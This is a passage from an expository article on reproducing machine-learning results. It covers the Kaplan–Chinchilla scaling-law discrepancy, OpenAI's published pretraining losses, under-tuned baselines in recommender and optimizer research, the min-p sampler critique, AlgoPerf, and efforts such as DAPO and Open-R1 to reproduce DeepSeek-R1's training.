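The correction did not change Chinchilla's main conclusion, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the original guidance held up when its analysis was perturbed. The correction most affected people who had copied the constants into their own work, including theorists trying to explain scaling laws and researchers weighing the cost of training a model against that of running it.

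The new constants are not very precise either. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, they are compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. They also depend on the formula having the right shape. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which predicted losses more accurately than Chinchilla's in most of the paper's tests, including tests on models larger than those used for fitting.

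### Explaining the older law with small models

The recovered data came from Hoffmann's runs, so refitting them could not show why Kaplan's runs had led to a different law. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained new models to find out. They used 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two collections of web text. They first copied the main features of Kaplan's set-up and got an exponent close to his. Then they corrected its faults in turn. These are the results for RefinedWeb, the larger collection:

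| Set-up | Exponent *a* | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate lowered during each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, constant learning rate | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan's team left out the compute used by the model's last layer, which turns internal values into a probability for each token. This understates the compute by about 90% in the smallest models and about 10% in a large model, where the last layer is a small part of the whole.

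The next fault was in the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than a small model on a small budget should have trained in total. The small models therefore needed extra text to get through it. This made the best amount of data look too high at low budgets, so the best model size seemed to grow too quickly as budgets rose.

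Every model also used the same batch size, about 524,000 tokens. As a result, small models at their best training length got only a few hundred updates, which was probably too few. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size and learning rate for each model size, along with a setting that controls how smoothly the optimiser averages past gradients. With these changes, the exponent fell to 0.497, and the law predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's for the amount of compute used to train Chinchilla.

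Hoffmann's team had instead suggested that the two laws disagreed because Kaplan had not matched the gradual lowering of the learning rate to the length of each run, and had shown that such a mismatch makes the loss worse. Porian and colleagues found that correcting the mismatch changed the exponent by only 0.03. Their final version did not lower the learning rate at all and still agreed with Hoffmann's law. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the disagreement to Kaplan's use of models that had not finished training, but Porian's final version also took measurements partway through runs, which is evidence against that explanation too.

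### Why a small rerun was enough

Porian's team had enough compute because the experiments it was checking were small, whereas a lack of compute was a concern with the chip-placement reruns. The team used about as much compute as Kaplan's, but far less than Hoffmann's.

The claim was also easier to check with small models because it was about an exponent, the slope of a line through results at many sizes. An error that affects only the small models tilts the whole line, and all the faults the team found are worst in small models and fade as models grow. The team could reproduce both the right answer and the wrong one. When it put back the first two faults but kept the tuned settings, it got 0.717, close to Kaplan's adjusted 0.73. That is stronger evidence about the cause than a rerun that only gets a different result from the original.

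Each experiment with a fixed learning-rate schedule took 1.54 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/3,800 of the compute used to train Chinchilla. If a GPU sustains 100 trillion operations per second, this is about 430 GPU-hours, or just over two days on an eight-GPU machine. Small models use GPUs less efficiently, so the real time would be longer. Training Chinchilla on the same machine would take 23 years.

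The search for good settings took 2.04 × 10²⁰ operations, more than one such experiment did, and is the part most open to objection. Porian and colleagues trained every model in the search on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann's law predicts, so the chosen settings might favour that ratio. They estimated that better tuning would change little, and the same settings gave an exponent of 0.518 on the second collection of text, where they had done no tuning. Their results still cannot show that the law holds at Chinchilla's scale. The evidence for that comes from Hoffmann's own runs and from the later models that followed the law.

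The law also covers only the lowest loss for a given training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model for longer because it costs less to run. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A more recent set of published losses gives outsiders far less information. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the log-perplexity (another name for the loss defined above) of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Base models have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. He proposed that AI companies use log-perplexity to set shared safety limits on development, so errors in the figures could have practical consequences.

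METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two joined straight lines to the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

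Anyone can repeat this calculation from the published points and try other fits. The faster fall is easy to see, but the factor of seven is sensitive to small changes in the earlier rate, because it comes from dividing by that rate, which is very small. If the earlier rate had been 0.039 a year, the factor would be four. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written report on the Swedish news site Techkoll, METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on the fit.

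Outsiders cannot check the losses, since they have neither OpenAI's code nor most of its base models. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase collected several doubts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have adjusted the figures. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the unadjusted loss would understate progress in the earlier period. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and notes that recent models train on more code.

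Outsiders can test the last concern on models whose parameters are public. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Vladimir Ivanov, 2026) measured the loss of 19 such models on web text, code and other material, after adjusting for their different tokenizers. The results on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated. This makes it less likely that the choice of code as test data produced OpenAI's curve, but the training data may have varied among OpenAI's models in ways that it did not among these 19.

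The acceleration is harder to explain. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, ten times as much compute removes about a third of the loss above *E*, so each further tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement. If compute had grown at a steady rate, the loss should have fallen more slowly over time. Either OpenAI's compute budgets grew much faster in 2026 or its methods improved, and the record does not include the parameter counts, token counts or compute needed to tell which. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

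In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the sharp bend reflects one company's setbacks and is weak evidence about the field. Figures from Anthropic give this account some support. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling before then. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

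### Faults in the analysis and faults in the runs

Some published results can be checked without the underlying data. In the Chinchilla paper, the exponents for model size and data must add up to 1. The intervals published for the third method were 0.454 to 0.455 for model size and 0.542 to 0.543 for data, so the highest possible sum is 0.998. Readers could have seen from these figures that something was wrong with the method two years before anyone recovered the data.

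Faults in the training runs are harder to find without retraining. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, who studied the same conflict independently of Porian's team, reanalysed the data that Besiroglu's team had recovered. They found the error in counting the last layer, because that is a matter of arithmetic, but missed the warm-up problem. Their small experiments reproduced an exponent near 0.73 instead of 0.88. In one of Kaplan's published figures, the best number of training steps was often close to or below the 3,000 steps of warm-up. A careful reader could have suspected the warm-up problem from this figure, but measuring its effect on the exponent required new runs.

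The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside are a similar case. Some had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar budgets, and the plot doesn't show why. The formula might fail for large models trained on very little data, or something might have gone wrong in training. Including the runs raises *B* from about 2,085 to 12,530 and the best ratio to 25.6 tokens per parameter, but does not change the main conclusion. Finding out what happened would require the original logs or new runs.

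Re-analysis can miss an error that affects every run equally. If a faulty evaluation program had added 0.1 to every loss, the refit would give an *E* 0.1 too high, the other constants would stay the same, and the formula would fit just as well.

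## Under-tuned baselines in recommender systems and language-model optimizers

Badly chosen hyperparameters caused part of the disagreement between the two scaling laws. They can also make a new method look better than an old one when researchers tune their own method carefully but spend little effort tuning the baseline. A shortage of compute makes this harder to avoid, but it also happens in fields where most researchers have enough compute to rerun the baseline.

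### Old recommender methods, run with more care

A recommender system predicts which films or products a person will like. One standard test uses MovieLens 10M, a public collection of ten million film ratings. Researchers hide a random tenth of the ratings, train on the rest and predict the hidden ones. The score is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error, so a lower score is better.

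The usual baseline is matrix factorization. It gives each user and each film a list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training adjusts the numbers to fit the known ratings. A Bayesian version averages the predictions from many plausible sets of numbers instead of using one set.

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, reran both versions and compared them with the figures in earlier papers.

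| Method | Who ran it | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | Developers of newer methods | 0.8256 and 0.803 |
| Matrix factorization | Rendle and colleagues | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization | Developers of newer methods | 0.8197 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization | Rendle and colleagues | 0.7633 |
| LLORMA (2013) | Its developers | 0.7815 |
| MRMA (2017), the best newer method | Its developers | 0.7634 |
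| Bayesian version with data on timing and viewing | Rendle and colleagues | 0.7485 |

The rerun Bayesian baseline came within 0.0001 of the best newer method, a gap too small to matter. The baseline in the last row adds techniques that researchers had known for almost a decade, and it beats the best newer method by about 0.015. The newer methods had improved by only 0.018 between 2013 and 2017.

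The earlier figures were already a reason for caution, because RSVD (0.8256) and Biased MF (0.803) are essentially the same method, yet their figures differ by more than four years of apparent progress.

Statistical tests did not reveal that the baselines were under-tuned. One paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline, but a better set-up changed its error by 0.056, about 140 times as much. The standard deviation measures how much a score varies across repeated runs of the same set-up, and a poor set-up can give very consistent scores. Public code doesn't help much either, because rerunning it with the same settings gives the same weak result.

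Even a hyperparameter search may not make up for a lack of experience. A newcomer may search too narrow a range, or not know that a method needs shuffled data or early stopping. Yehuda Koren, who helped rerun the baselines, had unusual expertise because he had been on the team that won the Netflix Prize, a film-rating prediction contest that ended in 2009.

That contest rewarded low error regardless of how entrants achieved it, so they kept improving old methods. An early version of matrix factorization had an error of 0.93, and later entrants lowered it to 0.8985 with the same basic method. About 0.007 of this drop comes from a difference in the test data. The rest is roughly a quarter of the improvement that won the prize. Academic researchers have less reason to do this work, because journals and conferences seldom value a better score from an old method.

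Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods might also improve with more tuning. Their reruns therefore show that the published ranking was unreliable, but not which method would perform best if experts tuned all of them.

### How a weak figure spreads

The MovieLens figures show how one poor run can affect years of work. If a paper gives the Bayesian baseline as 0.8197, a new method that scores 0.78 looks like a large advance. The next paper quotes both figures and reports 0.77, and a later one reaches 0.763. Each paper correctly states that its method beat the earlier figures, but a well-tuned baseline would have scored 0.7633. Readers also trust the weak figure more as more papers print it, even if they all copied it from one run. Two of the papers that Rendle and colleagues cite give exactly 0.8197, which suggests copying.

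A weak baseline can mislead researchers even after people stop quoting it. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, point out that researchers often compare a new neural network only with other neural networks. If those earlier networks beat only weak baselines, a new network that improves on them may still be worse than a simple method left out of the comparison.

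They tested this on 18 papers published at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that used neural networks to choose a short list of items for each user. They counted a paper as reproducible if its code worked with minimal changes and at least one of its datasets was available with the original split into training and test data. Seven papers qualified, and the team could not check whether the results of the other 11 were correct.

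The team then compared the seven neural networks with simple methods, such as recommending items that similar users had liked. It tried 35 settings for each simple method on each dataset and used the published settings for the networks. Simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

One of the six was CMN, a network from 2018. Its developers published its best settings but not how they tuned the baselines. On one dataset, CMN included the hidden item among its first five suggestions 42% of the time, while recommending the most popular items to everyone did so 54% of the time. CMN beat the personalized simple methods on that dataset, but at least two of them beat it on every measure on the other two datasets. In a longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in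 Recommender Systems Research* (2019), the count rose to 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

Raff and colleagues describe similar errors in metric learning, which trains networks to judge how alike two items are. Researchers had changed the network's layers and optimizer along with the technique they were testing, so the technique seemed to help more than it did.

### Optimizers and the claim of double speed

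An optimizer is the rule that updates a model's parameters during training. Most developers of language models use AdamW, which changes each parameter *w* as follows:

*w* ← *w* − η*m*/(√*v* + ε) − ηλ*w*

Here η is the learning rate, *m* is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients and *v* is a running average of their squares. Dividing by √*v* gives smaller steps to parameters with large gradients. The small number ε prevents division by zero, and λ sets the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

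AdamW treats each parameter separately. Newer matrix-based optimizers, such as Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's parameters as a table of numbers and adjust the whole update together. Muon makes the update about equally strong in every direction, so a few dominant directions do not take up most of the step.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists eight optimizers that were supposed to train language models twice as fast as AdamW, meaning that AdamW needs twice as much text to reach the same loss. Small tuning errors can greatly change the measured speedup, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute.

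Several of the papers that claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW had taken its settings from the GPT-3 recipe, which has a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate and made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. An optimizer that is twice as fast as AdamW with the original recipe might therefore be no faster than a well-tuned AdamW. In Wen and colleagues' own setup for a model of similar size, AdamW's best learning rate was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value, though other settings differed too.

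The team compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. It trained them on one to eight times the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann's law recommends. A single run at the largest size and length takes about 3,900 GPU-hours, or 20 days on an eight-GPU machine, if each GPU sustains 100 trillion operations per second. Trying dozens of settings for each optimizer at that size would cost far too much for most groups, so the team tuned in three stages:

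1. For six combinations of smaller models and training lengths, it changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a list and kept a change if the loss fell by more than 0.003. It repeated this until no change helped.
2. For six more combinations, it tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with model size or training length.
3. It fitted a formula to the results and used it to predict good settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

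After this tuning, the fastest optimizer was about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the largest size and longest training, AdamW averaged 67.2% on a set of standard tests and Muon averaged 67.0%, so Muon's remaining advantage in loss did not lead to a higher average score.

Tuning a baseline can fail because of a problem outside the search, as it did with Sophia, one of the eight. Its developers tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program didn't fully shuffle the training text, which greatly lowered AdamW's best rate. With shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia on models under half a billion parameters.

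### Whether the advantage shrinks with size

The fall to 1.1 matters because companies train much larger models. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters. But at 1.2 billion parameters, they had run a full search only for AdamW at the shortest training length. Muon's settings at that size came from the formula alone, so poorly predicted settings could explain part of the fall.

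Qiu and colleagues found a steady speed-up of about 1.4 for the matrix-based optimizers Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer on the smallest model and adjusted the settings for larger ones by rules based on layer width. For Muon, they kept the learning rate of most layers the same and reduced weight decay in inverse proportion to width. When they instead reduced both in inverse proportion to width, which works well for AdamW, Muon's speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. They also tried doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay on larger models and found no improvement.

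This is good evidence that bad scaling rules can make a real advantage disappear. It does not prove that Wen's team made this mistake, because the two studies used different data and batch sizes, and Qiu's team trained its models on only 20 tokens per parameter.

In a follow-up by some of the first team, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) again found a speed-up of about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters with ordinary weight decay. When they held the overall size of each layer's parameters fixed instead, the speed-up was 20% to 30%. The smaller figure therefore seems to reflect how researchers control the size of the parameters, rather than a limit on matrix-based optimizers. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) also reports that SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of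 tokens, which goes against the forecast for seven billion.

Even a real advantage in loss per token may not help the person training the model. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW on one A100. With equal amounts of data, Muon won in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal time, AdamW had a 3% to 7% lower average loss over training on two small language models, because Muon's updates took more than half of the training time. This result probably does not apply to large models with better software, where other researchers have found much smaller slowdowns from Muon's updates. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that later training can also change the ranking, with AdamW doing better after fine-tuning if the original training used enough data.

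### Two benchmarks, two rankings

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) made a similar comparison at the same time as Wen's team, training 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters in about 30,000 GPU-hours. Their two best optimizers at 720 million parameters were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of the gradients to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces noise in the gradients. Wen's team found that Muon and SOAP beat MARS but did not test AdEMAMix, so the two studies directly conflict only on MARS.

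Wen and colleagues attribute most of the conflict to batch size. Semenov's team used batches of about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens for its most thoroughly tuned small models, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. Gradients from small batches are noisier, which favours optimizers that average out noise. Wen's team had hardware equivalent to about 12 H100s, which runs efficiently only with large batches, while Semenov's team seems to have used between one and eight. The available hardware may therefore have affected which optimizer ranked first.

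Batch size cannot explain everything, because MARS also did well in Semenov's tests with batches of a million tokens. At that scale, the teams also tuned learning rates differently. Wen's team generally found that rates between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best for its 520-million-parameter models, while Semenov's team used 0.001 to 0.002 for its larger models, with some rates carried over from smaller ones. Wen's team also tuned a separate learning rate for some of the layers in Muon. Nobody has swapped these settings between the two set-ups, which would be the obvious way to find the cause.

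Semenov and colleagues tested an earlier claim for SOAP by training models of 583 million parameters with their own settings and with settings close to those in SOAP's original paper. The settings differed in the final learning rate, the weight decay and an extra term in the loss. With their own settings, AdamW beat SOAP, reversing the published ranking.

### The expected best of several tries

Some of these disputes are about which settings people tried. The number of tries also matters, because the best score from many tries tends to be higher than the best from a few, even if the method is no better. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) showed how researchers can use the scores they already have to calculate the expected best score for a given number of tries.

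Suppose someone picks *n* settings at random and keeps the best score, *V*ₙ*. All *n* scores are at or below some value *v* with probability P(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ, where *V* is the score from one try. The expected best score is then

E[*V*ₙ*] = Σ *v* × [P(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(*V* < *v*)ⁿ]

where the sum covers every possible score. For example, imagine a method that gives an accuracy of 70%, 75% or 80%, each with probability one third, depending on the settings. With two tries, the expected best is

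70 × (1/3)² + 75 × [(2/3)² − (1/3)²] + 80 × [1 − (2/3)²] = 77.2

| Tries | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 77.2% |
| 3 | 78.3% |
| 10 | 79.9% |

If a researcher tries ten settings for a new method and one for the baseline, the new method will lead by 4.9 points on average, even if the two are equally good. Each extra try adds less than the one before, so giving one method 100 tries and the other 50 would hardly matter here. It could matter much more for a method with many hyperparameters and few good settings.

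When two methods respond differently to tuning, which one scores higher can depend on how many settings are tried. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 settings each for logistic regression (a simple linear method) and a small neural network on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. With fewer than about ten tries, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy, and with more tries the network did. They also estimated that random search would need 55 tries, or 18 GPU-days, to match the published score of a question-answering model whose original paper had not reported its tuning.

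Readers usually can't do this calculation for a published result. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 language-processing papers from a 2018 conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of tries and 8% gave the ranges searched.

A comparison with unequal tuning budgets is still useful if the method with fewer tuning trials wins, because more tuning for it would not change the result. If the other method wins, the cause could be the method, the extra tuning or both. The same reasoning applies to the low-budget rerun of Google's chip-placement method.

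Giving both methods the same number of tries does not make a comparison completely fair. Researchers often know from experience where to search for an established method's best settings. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 settings each for AdamW and Muon, then calculated how much worse the result would be, on average, if they had tried fewer. With one random setting, the loss over training was 7.5% above the best for AdamW and 13.7% above it for Muon. With five, the gaps were 0.4% and 1.7%. Giving each method the same very small number of tries would therefore have favoured AdamW, at least with the ranges they chose.

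### An advantage that disappeared with equal tuning

Min-p is a sampler, a rule for choosing the next token from a language model's probabilities. It discards every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. The older top-p sampler keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, and basic sampling discards none. The paper that introduced min-p claimed better quality and diversity than both of these methods, and reviewers gave the paper the 18th-highest score of all submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading conference.

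*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling in one of the original min-p paper's evaluations, where a language model judged creative writing. The original paper had also reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01 rather than 50.14) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07 rather than 50.43). Choosing the higher score for both would have cut min-p's lead from 1.94 points to 1.58.

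To equalize the tuning, Schaeffer and colleagues ran the samplers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems also used in the original paper. They tested 31 values of temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. For every sampler except basic sampling, they also tested six values of the sampler's own hyperparameter. Then, for each number of settings from one to 100, they drew that many settings for each sampler, kept the best score, and averaged it over 150 draws. This average estimates the same quantity as the formula above.

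When each sampler was tried with the same number of settings, min-p did about as well as the others or slightly worse. Its developers objected that the prompts had the wrong format for most of the models. Schaeffer and colleagues reran the tests with the standard format, and min-p did better than the other samplers on two of 12 models.

The two sets of tests took about 6,000 A100 GPU-hours, although they involved no training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $12,000, so a fair comparison can be expensive even for a method that costs almost nothing to use.

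The test covers only one mathematics benchmark, while the claims for min-p were largely about creative writing at high temperatures. Taking the best score over all temperatures also hides any advantage that exists only at high ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found weak signs of such an advantage in the original paper's human ratings, but all the samplers produced worse text at those temperatures. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an official track of the NeurIPS conference, gave the critique an Outstanding Paper Award.

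### Fixing the rules in advance

If researchers agree on a tuning budget before they run anything, they can't give their own methods extra tries. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl et al., 2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark for optimizers and other training algorithms that fixes the budget this way. Every entry trains the same models on the same hardware and is scored on how long it takes to reach fixed targets, so slow updates count against an optimizer even if it needs less data.

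The benchmark has two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, entrants submit an optimizer and the ranges of settings to search, and the organizers test a limited number of settings from those ranges. Under self-tuning, the algorithm must choose its own settings during training, with a time limit three times as long. Both make ease of tuning part of the result, so an optimizer that works well only at one hard-to-find setting should do badly.

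The organizers also test each entry on randomly chosen variants of the known tasks, to discourage entrants from fitting their settings to those tasks. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of the first competition, describes changes to these rules. For example, the organizers used only one variant each for ImageNet and the speech dataset LibriSpeech.

Such a benchmark needs a lot of computing because every entry has to run many times. For example, testing one optimizer on eight tasks with five settings and five repeats would take 200 training runs. Dahl and colleagues suggest that researchers who need larger experiments look for collaborators with the resources. Small groups can still run the benchmark and report the raw times if they follow the rules.

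Fixed conditions also limit what the results apply to. Wen and colleagues report that the competition's results were consistent with their finding that matrix-based optimizers can beat AdamW. But a ranking from one type of machine and a fixed set of tasks may change with larger batches, faster software or a model with billions of parameters.

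## DeepSeek-R1 and the attempts to reproduce its training

AlgoPerf can apply fixed rules to optimizers because every entrant submits working code. DeepSeek, however, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 without the training code, so people who wanted to check the result first had to work out how to reproduce the training.

### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using only reinforcement learning. The model answered questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a simple program can check the final answer. Training rewarded the model for answering correctly and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers, but did not score the reasoning itself.

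The algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of *G* answers, 16 in DeepSeek's runs. If answer *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, if four of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

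An older algorithm, PPO, estimates the expected reward with a second network about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two on mathematics problems. PPO did much worse than GRPO when one hyperparameter was left at its usual default of 0.95, but almost as well when DeepSeek raised it to 1.0.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer and increasingly included checks of earlier work.

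R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added more stages to make R1. It trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, and then trained on about 800,000 further examples, most of them correct answers from an intermediate version. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024.

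### What DeepSeek disclosed

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, along with a paper describing the training. It did not release the training code or data, so outsiders could check R1's test scores but not its training.

*Nature* published an updated version of the paper in September 2025, which included the $294,000 training cost given earlier. R1-Zero accounted for most of that cost because it used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, while R1 used the same GPUs for about 80. The largest omission is the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) supports that figure. It puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, which implies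 about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining, or $5.3 million at DeepSeek's rate of $2 per hour. The disclosed $294,000 is therefore about 5% of the total including the base model.

The sum also leaves out preparatory work. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported that DeepSeek ran pilot experiments with a model of about 30 billion parameters on A100s, chips it had not previously acknowledged owning. Before that, it had tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which failed to improve. Someone who starts from the published base model and already knows the recipe could avoid these costs, so $294,000 is a reasonable estimate for repeating the later stages but far too low for creating R1.

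### DAPO

In March 2025 a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published its own training system with the code and data. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce a smaller experiment from DeepSeek's paper rather than R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. The experiment applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had reported that the trained model scored 47% on AIME 2024. The DAPO team's first run, with plain GRPO, reached 30%.

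The team then added five changes one after another:

| Set-up | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| Overlong filtering added | 36% | 6 |
| Clip-higher added | 38% | 2 |
| Soft overlong punishment added | 41% | 3 |
| Token-level loss added | 42% | 1 |
| Dynamic sampling added | 50% | 8 |

**Overlong filtering** drops unfinished answers that hit the length limit from the training calculation. The usual practice is to penalize them as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. Training became much steadier when the team left them out.

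**Clip-higher** raises the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability. Most implementations stop rewarding an increase beyond 20%, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Unusual continuations therefore stay rare, and the 16 answers to a question become nearly identical. The team raised the limit on increases to 28% but kept the limit on decreases at 20%, because loosening it would let rare tokens disappear.

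**Soft overlong punishment** replaces a sudden penalty for length with a gradual one. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing. The penalty then grows evenly to a full point at 20,480 tokens, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

**Token-level loss** averages over all the tokens together, so each counts equally. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer first, then over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. The model therefore learns too little from good long answers and gets too little correction for long stretches of gibberish. DAPO's switch to token-level loss added only one point, but the team found that it made training more stable.

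**Dynamic sampling** removes questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong, because those answers have zero advantage. Without it, less of each batch would contribute to learning as the model improves and gets more questions right every time. The program keeps generating answers to new questions until it has filled the batch with questions that have both correct and wrong answers.

The five gains only roughly measure how much each change contributes. The team added the changes in one order, and a different order could give different gains. One AIME problem counts for 3.3 points, so three of the five gains are smaller than a single problem. The team averaged over 32 attempts at the test, which reduces the randomness in the answers but not the variation between training runs, and the paper includes no estimate of that variation. The total gain of 20 points, or six problems, is much harder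 to attribute to chance.

For the same reason, DAPO matched DeepSeek's 47% but did not clearly beat it. The two teams also used different temperature and top-p settings for the test. DAPO took half as many training steps, but not necessarily half the compute, because dynamic sampling generates answers that it then discards. *DAPO* gives neither the number of GPUs nor the GPU-hours, so readers cannot estimate the run's cost or compare its compute with DeepSeek's.

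Matching the score also does not show that DeepSeek's recipe produces it. DAPO trained only on mathematics, using 17,000 problems rewritten to have whole-number answers, while DeepSeek also used programming and science questions. DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, so it may have had less trouble with cut-off answers. It also kept a small penalty, which DAPO dropped, for drifting from an earlier version of the model.

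The DAPO team suspected that DeepSeek had left out important details, and the updated version of DeepSeek's paper supports this. In it, DeepSeek reports a clipping limit of 10 for one stage of R1's training, compared with the usual 0.2, and warns that a low limit can harm performance. With a limit of 10, a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.11 in one update. If DeepSeek used a similar value for its 32-billion-parameter model, a plain GRPO run with default settings did not follow its method, and that run's score of 30% is weak evidence against DeepSeek's 47%.

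### Open-R1

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, set out to rebuild all of R1's training in public. Its *Open R1* (2025) divides the work into three steps: copy DeepSeek's smaller models, reproduce R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and then reproduce the full sequence of stages. In May 2025, the project announced that it had completed the first step, but its list of updates doesn't announce completion of the other two.

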